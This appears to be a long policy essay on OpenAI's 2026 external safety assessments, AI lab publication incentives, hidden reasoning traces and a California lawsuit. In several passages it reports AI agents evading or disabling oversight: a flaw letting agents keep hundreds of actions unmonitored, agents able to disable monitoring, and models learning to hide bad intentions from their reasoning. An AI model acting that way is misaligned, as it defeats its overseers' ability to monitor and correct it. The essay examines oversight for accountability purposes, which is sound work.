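In separate work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August that year, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system that monitors the company's internal agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes their access to internal code, documents and some technical staff as deep. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. They found flaws, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

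The researchers' freedom to publish was much narrower. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. Withholding some of the detail was probably justified, since instructions for evading a monitor could help people evade it, but readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed only that kind of detail. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

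### Altman's promise and three dismissals

On 12 September, after Anthropic had pledged to accept embedded assessors with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, with what he called "employee-like access".

OpenAI published a more detailed plan ten days later. As Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is managing the risks of an activity adequately, and it must state its assumptions and the remaining risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence was sound, whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. They would also try to break the safeguards. OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and the right to request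 redactions.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October. According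 to Global News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they say in the letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and they urge the company to keep its promise about outside assessors.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Its research leaders say an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. They say the breach went beyond what the letter describes and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They also say OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

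In both accounts, the stated reason for the dismissals was the handling of information. The accounts differ on whether that was the real reason and whether the researchers did anything wrong. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, so outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but this has not fully happened, since OpenAI included METR among the assessors it named in November.

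The dismissals could still make assessors' work harder. An employee who reads both accounts learns that contact with an outside evaluator may end a career, but not what contact is allowed. Wang warned that colleagues would draw this conclusion. OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

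### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's, which the Substack newsletter thezvi quotes at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see | What it will publish |
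|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents, some researchers | A report on released models only |
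| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has the largest of the assessments with a published length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full-time, that comes to about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. They will test four claims:

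- training did not encourage models to subvert human control
- demanding tests do not draw out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan an attempt without leaving detectable reasoning, a clean record from internal use would be much less reassuring. Apollo will publish one report on what training encourages and a second on the other three claims.

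According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo will get the relevant code and datasets and can query versions of a model from partway through training. It will also see records of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including the rewards the model received, so it can look for cases where a model earned a reward by deceiving someone. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so it could miss a problem that began before the agreed period.

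Transluce's pilot with OpenAI is shorter and has a narrower subject. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December, including access to raw reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can also run some of its own tests. Checking OpenAI's tests for deception is a sensible use of a short pilot, because a deceptive model could pass them all if they are poor.

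Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but the terms as Transluce describes them don't explicitly prevent OpenAI from using it to keep out a known critic.

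METR's assessment covers only one training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. This should let METR follow up on unexpected results, which a fixed list of tests would not allow. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second, broader test of its monitoring, though the two sides still have to settle the scope.

Goodfire fits the word "assessor" least well. It will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which *thezvi* says looks a lot like contract work. The newsletter also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but there is reason to doubt that it is an independent check.

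### Who can remove what from a report

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, though Apollo's stated terms don't let OpenAI veto unfavorable findings. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". It may also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so simply to avoid an unfavorable finding.

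However, OpenAI can weaken an unfavourable finding by removing the evidence for it. For example, if Apollo concluded that a particular reward taught a model to hide its mistakes, OpenAI might redact the description of the reward as a trade secret. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and explain how the redaction affects it, but readers couldn't check the claim and would have to decide how far to trust Apollo.

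Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The latter could cover nearly everything Transluce learns on site. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public report would have to omit a finding that one of them was deceptive. The full version goes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so such a finding could still delay a release.

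Under another rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. If the monitoring records show the gap, Apollo can report it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it probably can't repeat the engineer's account.

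There is a fair argument for this rule, because employees can be mistaken and it prevents rumours from being published as findings. It also gives OpenAI control over the kind of fact that logs don't record.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee and, if necessary, approach the committee directly. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which has a stake in the company, so the committee is not a neutral judge, though Transluce describes it as independent.

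The best new term is probably the right to describe the limits on access. OpenAI can still refuse requests, but Transluce can report what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo, which calls these "meta-transparency" rights, says they were an essential part of the deal. By contrast, the testers whose contracts OpenAI excerpted in 2025 had to keep the terms secret, and METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions in the summer of 2026.

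OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a delay before publication so that the company can fix problems. The cooling-off periods are presumably there because labs fear that an assessor will take what they have learned straight to a rival.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. She says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to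 involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

That last condition is worrying so soon after the dismissals. Assessors should especially hear from employees who have seen something wrong and don't trust management, but under this rule management finds out about the conversation before it really starts.

The three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni says that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already committed to far more, and says nobody had a good answer. Korbak calls the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly.

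OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

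"Employee-like" is a vague standard, since labs don't let every employee see everything. METR is more precise in its October proposal for assessing alignment, where it says that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. The proposal also includes a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's agreed scope is "less expansive". According to *thezvi*, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, calls the METR collaboration extremely narrow but considers the four arrangements a reasonable first step.

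The agreements also fall short of OpenAI's own September plan in one respect, because the plan included checking whether staff had followed the conditions of a safety case. *Thezvi* points out that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo or Transluce may come across evidence about this, but neither has agreed to investigate it.

OpenAI may nonetheless have met a weaker commitment. OpenAI says in the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the assessments support its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". As OpenAI describes it, that clause requires an assessment but doesn't specify how much the assessor must see. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that showed its assessors very little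 might damage its reputation but would face no legal penalty under it.

Anthropic seems to have moved faster on its own pledge. It says METR staff already had employee-like access there in October, a month before OpenAI named its assessors. TecnoAndroid credits Anthropic with the idea of embedded assessors but says OpenAI appears to be the first to act on it. Whether METR's staff have more access than the assessors at OpenAI depends on the same practical details, such as whether they can read internal messages and speak to employees without management's approval.

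OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a roughly eight-week assessment in early 2027. It would include more models and information about how test results affect decisions to release them. That would bring Transluce closer to checking whether OpenAI acts on its own safety evidence, but the two organisations haven't finalised the details.

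## How a lab decides what to publish and what to keep

OpenAI's agreements with its outside assessors set out what the company may ask them to remove from a report. Findings by a lab's own staff usually have no such protection, and a manager can decide to keep them internal. Outside researchers then have to rediscover the problem before they can work on it.

### What a lab gains and loses

Suppose a lab's staff discover that one of its models hides its mistakes during long tasks. If the lab publishes this, outside researchers may find the cause and a fix, partly at their own expense. Publishing also helps with hiring, because many scientists want to publish their work, and it can earn the trust of customers and regulators. The lab that describes a problem first may influence how others measure it, which could be valuable when governments write rules.

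A lab may decide not to publish a paper about a flaw in a product it is selling. Publication would make the flaw public, and someone suing the company could use the paper as evidence. Rivals might also learn from it how the lab trains its models, and some findings would help criminals.

A simple condition combines these considerations. The lab publishes when:

pV + R > L + D + M

- p is the chance that outsiders solve the problem because the lab published it
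- V is the value of the solution to the lab
- R is the gain in reputation, hiring and influence
- L is the profit lost to rivals
- D is the legal and public damage to the lab
- M is the lab's share of any harm from misuse

The numbers here are invented for illustration, in millions of dollars. If p is 0.2, V is 50, R is 5, L is 4, D is 6 and M is 1, the lab publishes:

Gains: 0.2 × 50 + 5 = 15

Costs: 4 + 6 + 1 = 11

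If the lab's lawyers raise their estimate of D from 6 to 12, the costs come to 17 and the lab keeps the finding private. The public value of the finding hasn't changed, since a fix would protect just as many people. The lab would now publish only if p were above 0.24, so funding that made outsiders slightly more likely to succeed could reverse its decision.

The lab's choice can differ from the public's interest in either direction. Suppose a solution would be worth $300 million to everyone together, including the lab. With a 20% chance of success, the expected benefit is $60 million.

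| Finding | Lab's gains | Lab's costs | Lab's choice | Expected public benefit | Expected harm from misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low legal risk | 15 | 11 | Publish | 60 | 10 |
| High legal risk | 15 | 17 | Withhold | 60 | 10 |
| Easily misused | 15 | 11 | Publish | 60 | 100 |

In the last row, the lab publishes something it should have kept, because most of the harm falls on strangers who may never trace it to the paper. A lab that follows its own interests can therefore be too open as well as too secretive.

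In practice, a lab can also delay a paper, publish a summary or show the full version only to people it trusts. Nobody knows the true values of p or D, and the people estimating them may include the manager whose product the paper would make look bad.

### Why companies sometimes give inventions away

Economists have studied a similar choice in other industries. *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) examines "free revealing", in which companies and institutions invent something for their own use and then reveal it to everyone without payment. A manufacturer may improve the invention and sell it back to the inventor, but it will also sell it to the inventor's rivals.

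Their model has two competing firms, one of which has an invention that adds δ to its profits. If the firm reveals the invention, a manufacturer can increase its value by a fraction µ, and each firm pays c to adopt the improved version. The rival gets only a fraction γ of the benefit, because the inventor designed the invention for its own needs. Each dollar the rival gains costs the inventor α dollars, where α is close to 1 if they compete fiercely and close to 0 if they sell to different customers. The inventor does better by revealing when:

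(1 + µ)δ − αγ(1 + µ)δ − c > δ

For example, let δ be 100, µ be 1, γ be 0.5 and c be 25. The improved version is worth 200 to the inventor and 100 to the rival. If α is 0.5, revealing leaves the inventor with 200 − 50 − 25 = 125, which is better than the 100 it gets from secrecy. If α is 0.9, revealing leaves it with 200 − 90 − 25 = 85, so it keeps the secret. The manufacturer also needs the rival as a customer, and here the rival buys because the improved version is worth 50 more to it than the original and costs only 25.

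In the lab's condition, pV corresponds to the manufacturer's improvement and L to the rival's gain. Harhoff and colleagues deliberately left out reputation, so their model understates the case for revealing. It also leaves out lawsuits and misuse, which matter much less for library catalogues and blood-testing machines, two of their examples, than for frontier AI models. In the model, a manufacturer that goes ahead with an improvement is certain to achieve it, whereas a lab that publishes a problem may get no solution.

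Secrecy also tends to be temporary. Harhoff and colleagues cite a 1985 study of 100 American firms, which found that details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. Details may leak even faster from AI labs, since their researchers often move to competitors. L is therefore usually the loss of a head start, which is smaller than the loss of permanent exclusivity.

A firm may also reveal something to set the standard for its industry. IBM was the first to make computer chips with copper connections instead of aluminium, and it gradually shared parts of its process with rivals and equipment suppliers. New equipment was so expensive to develop that suppliers would build it only if they could sell it to the whole market. IBM wanted suppliers to design the equipment around its approach, but it started sharing only after it had a lead.

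When both firms in the model have similar inventions, each may reveal its own so that the manufacturer doesn't build only around the other's. Under strong competition, both can end up worse off than if neither had revealed anything.

### When a safety method also makes a better product

Training AI systems on which answers people prefer is a dual-use result. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. It addressed an alignment problem: people often can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system but can recognise it when they see it. The method later helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

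Neither company was selling a chatbot in 2017, so publishing cost them few sales. A comparable discovery now could be worth a great deal to a competitor. With the invented numbers above and D at 6, the lab publishes if L is 4 but withholds if L is more than 8. Having a product to protect could therefore be enough to reverse its decision about the same method.

It isn't obvious whether publishing the method made AI safer. Publication gave every developer a practical way to train models to refuse harmful requests. But the method also made models more useful, which attracted money and competitors, and it can reward a model for telling people what they want to hear. Someone more worried about badly behaved models than about competition between labs might be glad the researchers published it, and someone with the opposite priority might wish they hadn't.

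A lab can sincerely describe a result as safety research and still have a commercial reason not to publish it. It is more useful to ask how much the result would improve a rival's product, and how much it would reduce harm if the rival used it, than to ask whether the work is "really" about safety.

### Hidden reasoning

When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models in September 2024, it hid their raw chains of thought from users. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation, which cites user experience, competitive advantage and "the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". He takes "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on the reasoning, and he was unhappy with the decision.

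*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, by asimovaddendum, explains why hiding a model's reasoning from customers may also help with monitoring. If customers could read all the reasoning, the company would have a reason to train the model to make it more polite. The model might then learn to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning while still acting on them, which would make the reasoning useless for detecting problems.

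This argument supports hiding raw reasoning from customers, but hiding it from outside safety researchers can make it harder for them to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and answers.

By 2026, OpenAI was paying more attention to distillation, which means training one model on another's output. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises a company report published that November. OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from a larger model's exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries of it. In OpenAI's tests, attackers extracted protected reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2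 Astra.

OpenAI says it hides its models' exact reasoning because distillation can transfer dual-use skills, such as those for attacking computer systems. That is a legitimate public safety concern. But the experiment with smaller models shows that hiding the reasoning also protects OpenAI's business, since a competitor would learn less from a summary. Hiding it reduces both the safety risk and the business risk, and the experiment can't show which mattered more to OpenAI.

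O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. An agent's reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that the agent has stopped following instructions. A customer who can't read it may not find out until the agent has done something destructive.

Companies now commonly hide the raw reasoning of their proprietary models. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, they do this with models such as Claude Opus 4.8 to stop others from training on it. The article also describes research on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On certain prompts, Kimi K3's output was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers said this could not prove that Moonshot had distilled either model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended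 distillation as an important part of open-source AI, so the industry disagrees about whether to prevent it.

Labs already let a few outsiders, including METR for its Frontier Risk Report, see their models' raw reasoning. An assessor under contract is unlikely to use the text to train a competing model, so this access is much less risky for a lab than publication. Labs could offer similar terms to more university researchers without showing the text to every customer. This would protect much of the commercial secret, but only the approved researchers could check one another's conclusions.

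### Google DeepMind's publication review

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo. The restrictions particularly affected work that might reveal a valuable technique or expose a weakness in a product. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to outside research.

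A six-month embargo protects a lab's head start and does fairly little harm when the paper is theoretical, since most theoretical results will be just as true afterward. It does more harm when the paper describes a flaw in a model people are already using, because outsiders can't start on a fix and users don't know to be careful. By the time the paper appears, the company may have replaced the model, which makes the finding less embarrassing but also less useful.

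Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The first is easy to explain, since it would make Google's products look bad, but publishing a rival's weaknesses ought to help Google. DeepMind may have worried about retaliation or about appearing self-serving, or the details might have helped people misuse OpenAI's models. The last would be a public safety reason, but the reports don't give enough information to tell which reason applied.

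There is some evidence that the tighter publication rules may have hurt DeepMind's recruitment. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, found that DeepMind made 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. Worldwide, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

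Other reasons for leaving probably mattered at least as much. Current and former staff mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Anthropic had the best ratio in the data, at 22 hires for each departure, though it too keeps some of its safety work private. The figures are consistent with scientists valuing publishing, but they don't establish how many would have stayed under the old rules.

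Labs can also be slow to publish documents they have promised. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety testing. A DeepMind spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming", but it had not appeared a week later. OpenAI had also published the safety report for its Deep Research model weeks late. These delays are harder to justify than an embargo on a new technique, because people were already using the products.

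### OpenAI's economic research

Publishing economic research carries few safety risks. A study predicting that AI will eliminate many office jobs is of almost no use to criminals and doesn't help rivals build a better model. If a lab withholds such a study, the most likely reasons are doubts about its quality and concern about how the public and politicians will react.

WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms. Landymore writes in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that four sources told the magazine at least two members of the economic research team had left out of frustration. One of them, Tom Cunningham, described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm" in a farewell message to colleagues, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves,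 Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

Soon after he left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. He said people expected OpenAI to take responsibility for the outcomes because it was putting AI into the world. This is a reasonable view of a company's duties, but it doesn't really justify delaying bad news, because a government preparing for job losses would want the forecast even if OpenAI had no solution to offer.

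The evidence comes mostly from unnamed sources and people who had left unhappy, and neither Landymore nor eWeek identifies a particular study that OpenAI suppressed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether managers blocked sound research or rejected weak drafts. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until 2024, had already said it had become "hard" to publish on all the topics he considered important. According to Fortune (2024), Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

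### Why OpenAI published its perplexity figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published figures that labs typically treat as trade secrets. They show how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the publication date as 22 November 2026.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

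log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model about 0.76, where lower is better. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that small improvements in perplexity can bring surprising new abilities. The model at 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measures, until people can better understand and monitor AI systems.

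Pachocki acknowledges the trade-off, saying that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but that the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. In the condition, V is the value to OpenAI of an industry agreement, p is the chance that publishing leads to one, and L is what rivals gain from the figures. L may be small, because a competitor learns how far OpenAI has got but not how to catch up.

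Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also wanted to stay in the news and become the reference point for its competitors. The second motive resembles IBM's with copper. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so other labs can't repeat the test unless OpenAI shares the data. Microsoft repeated it with OpenAI's permission and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI work at Microsoft, said the industry would need different test data for wider comparisons.

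The measure has other weaknesses, several of which Pachocki acknowledges. For example, it misses improvements from chain-of-thought reasoning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have very similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of the progress in between.

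Anthropic had not published equivalent figures when the newsletter appeared. Nathan Calvin argues that the figures can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. *Thezvi* speculates that securities law might explain Anthropic's silence. The company had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December. If it released the figures then, investors might ask why its prospectus had left out an important number. Anthropic has not given this as a reason, but two labs with the same figures and the same views on safety could face different legal risks in publishing them.

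### How California's lawsuit changes the legal risk

California sued OpenAI six days before Pachocki's post. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The case could affect what every lab publishes, because a lawyer could use a company's own safety papers to show what it knew. The complaint cites OpenAI's published work, including an October disclosure that internal agents could disable monitoring and a later report that more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

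But California also faults OpenAI for a lack of transparency, so D should be the extra damage from publishing, compared with the damage the lab should expect if it keeps quiet:

D = damage if published − (chance of discovery × damage if discovered)

Suppose the lab would lose 12 by publishing. If it keeps quiet, there is a 50% chance that someone discovers the problem, and the lab would then lose 16 because of the cover-up. The expected loss from silence is 8, so D is only 4. In the earlier example, the lab's losses would fall from 17 to 9, and it would publish.

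When a state can issue subpoenas, it is fairly likely to discover findings that a lab didn't publish. Canceling a paper doesn't necessarily remove the evidence, since internal messages could show what the company knew. The lab's lawyers may still prefer not to publish, because a published admission is certain to reach the opposing side in a lawsuit.

It is hard to predict how much the lawsuit will cost OpenAI. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and it has named two defendants so far, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's company. If a court counted only the roughly 80 incidents that OpenAI reported to the state, the penalties would come to:

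80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is a trivial sum for OpenAI. But if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled as a separate violation, the penalties for a million people would be $2.5 billion per defendant. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, either of which could cost more than the penalties.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If a court appears to punish OpenAI mainly for what it disclosed, other labs will have a strong reason to say less about their own incidents. If the court focuses instead on unsafe testing and misleading assurances, they will have more reason to fix their testing and describe it accurately. Lawmakers could also encourage labs to publish by protecting good-faith safety disclosures from lawsuits, and could require them to report serious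 incidents.

### What a count of papers can't show

Researchers have tried to measure the labs' openness by counting their papers. Strauss and colleagues counted 383 company papers, or about six a month across the five companies. Their count shows which subjects the companies publish on, but not how much research they leave unpublished.

If one lab completes 50 safety projects and another completes 200, and each publishes 40, they tie on paper count, even though the first has published 80% of its work and the second only 20%. The second lab would look better on citations if its papers were more influential.

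The finding that companies neglect the harms their products cause once in use has two possible explanations. Companies may do little research on those harms, or they may study them privately using customer data that they don't want to discuss. The two explanations call for different responses, since a grant could pay for missing research but wouldn't make a company release a study it already had. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* partly addresses this uncertainty by considering companies' incentives to research each subject as well as what they publish, though a strong incentive doesn't prove that a company has done the research.

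Strauss and colleagues' data also stop in March 2025, just before the Financial Times reported DeepMind's tighter rules, so they are little help in judging the rules' effects. DeepMind has also moved staff from open-ended science to its Gemini models, so if it later publishes fewer papers, it may be withholding more research or simply doing less.

### Telling public safety from profit

A lab may withhold information to protect the public, such as instructions for making a virus more dangerous, or to protect its income, such as a cheaper way to train a chatbot. Both reasons can be legitimate, but a lab has an obvious incentive to present commercial secrecy as a safety measure. Outsiders can look for evidence of the real reason in how the lab withholds the information.

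Who else gets to see an unpublished finding is one clue to why the lab withheld it. A lab worried about misuse should be willing to show the finding to a government safety institute or vetted researchers, and to warn rivals whose models have the same flaw. If it shares the finding with the government but not with rivals' safety teams, a commercial motive is more likely. This isn't conclusive, because competition law and security concerns can also limit what rivals share.

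The length of a delay also helps show whether a lab is withholding research for safety or for commercial advantage. Instructions for a weapon will usually be about as dangerous after six months, but a training method will have lost some of its commercial value. A fixed six-month embargo therefore looks more like a way to protect the lab's lead over competitors. The exception is when the lab needs time to repair a flaw, in which case it should be able to say afterwards what it repaired.

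The best evidence would come from comparing how often a lab publishes favourable and unfavourable results on the same subject. Suppose a lab runs 40 tests of whether its models deceive users, and half give favourable results. If it publishes 18 of the favourable results and 6 of the unfavourable ones, the argument that it withholds results to prevent misuse looks weak, unless the unfavourable results contain details that would help an attacker. Even then, the lab could often remove those details and publish the rest.

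Outsiders can't compare the safety results a lab publishes with all the tests it ran, because they don't know how many there were. A lab could fix this by registering each safety project before it has any results, with a date, a short description and the question it will answer. If the lab withheld a paper, it would record the reason. An independent reviewer could read the confidential entries and publish the totals. For particularly dangerous findings, an outside board could decide whether to publish, as an outside board does for the Frontier Model Forum's study of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory.

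Registration would take staff time, and even short descriptions might reveal to rivals what a lab is working on. Delaying the public part by a year could reduce that problem. It would be harder to stop a lab from avoiding projects likely to produce bad news, or from investigating them informally without registering them. A reviewer would need to talk to staff as well as read the register to find out what the lab had chosen not to study.

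## Whether a funder's money changes the findings

A register of safety projects would show which results a lab had withheld, but not whether the lab's money had influenced the outside researchers it pays, who may sincerely believe everything they publish.

### How money could influence a study

Suppose a lab pays a professor to find out whether its chatbot deceives users. The lab can influence the question by funding research on factual lies but not on flattery that keeps people subscribed. It can choose a professor who has already argued that deception is rare. If it helps design the study, it can suggest short conversations, even though the model mostly deceives people in long ones. It can also stop the professor from publishing an unfavorable result.

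Money can affect the interpretation too. If the model deceived users in 3% of conversations, the professor could call this rare, or point out that it means 30,000 deceptive conversations in every million.

Researchers may also censor themselves because they want more work or continued access. Suppose an evaluator expects to earn $3 million from a lab over the next three years, and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it all from 10% to 40%:

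(0.4 − 0.1) × $3 million = $900,000

On average, the harsh report would cost the evaluator $900,000, even if nobody at the lab made a threat. Unpaid evaluators can face the same pressure, because they would have little to publish without access to the models.

### Sponsored drug trials

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare. In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers that had made such comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials in total. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* summarizes their review.

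| Outcome, sponsored against other studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
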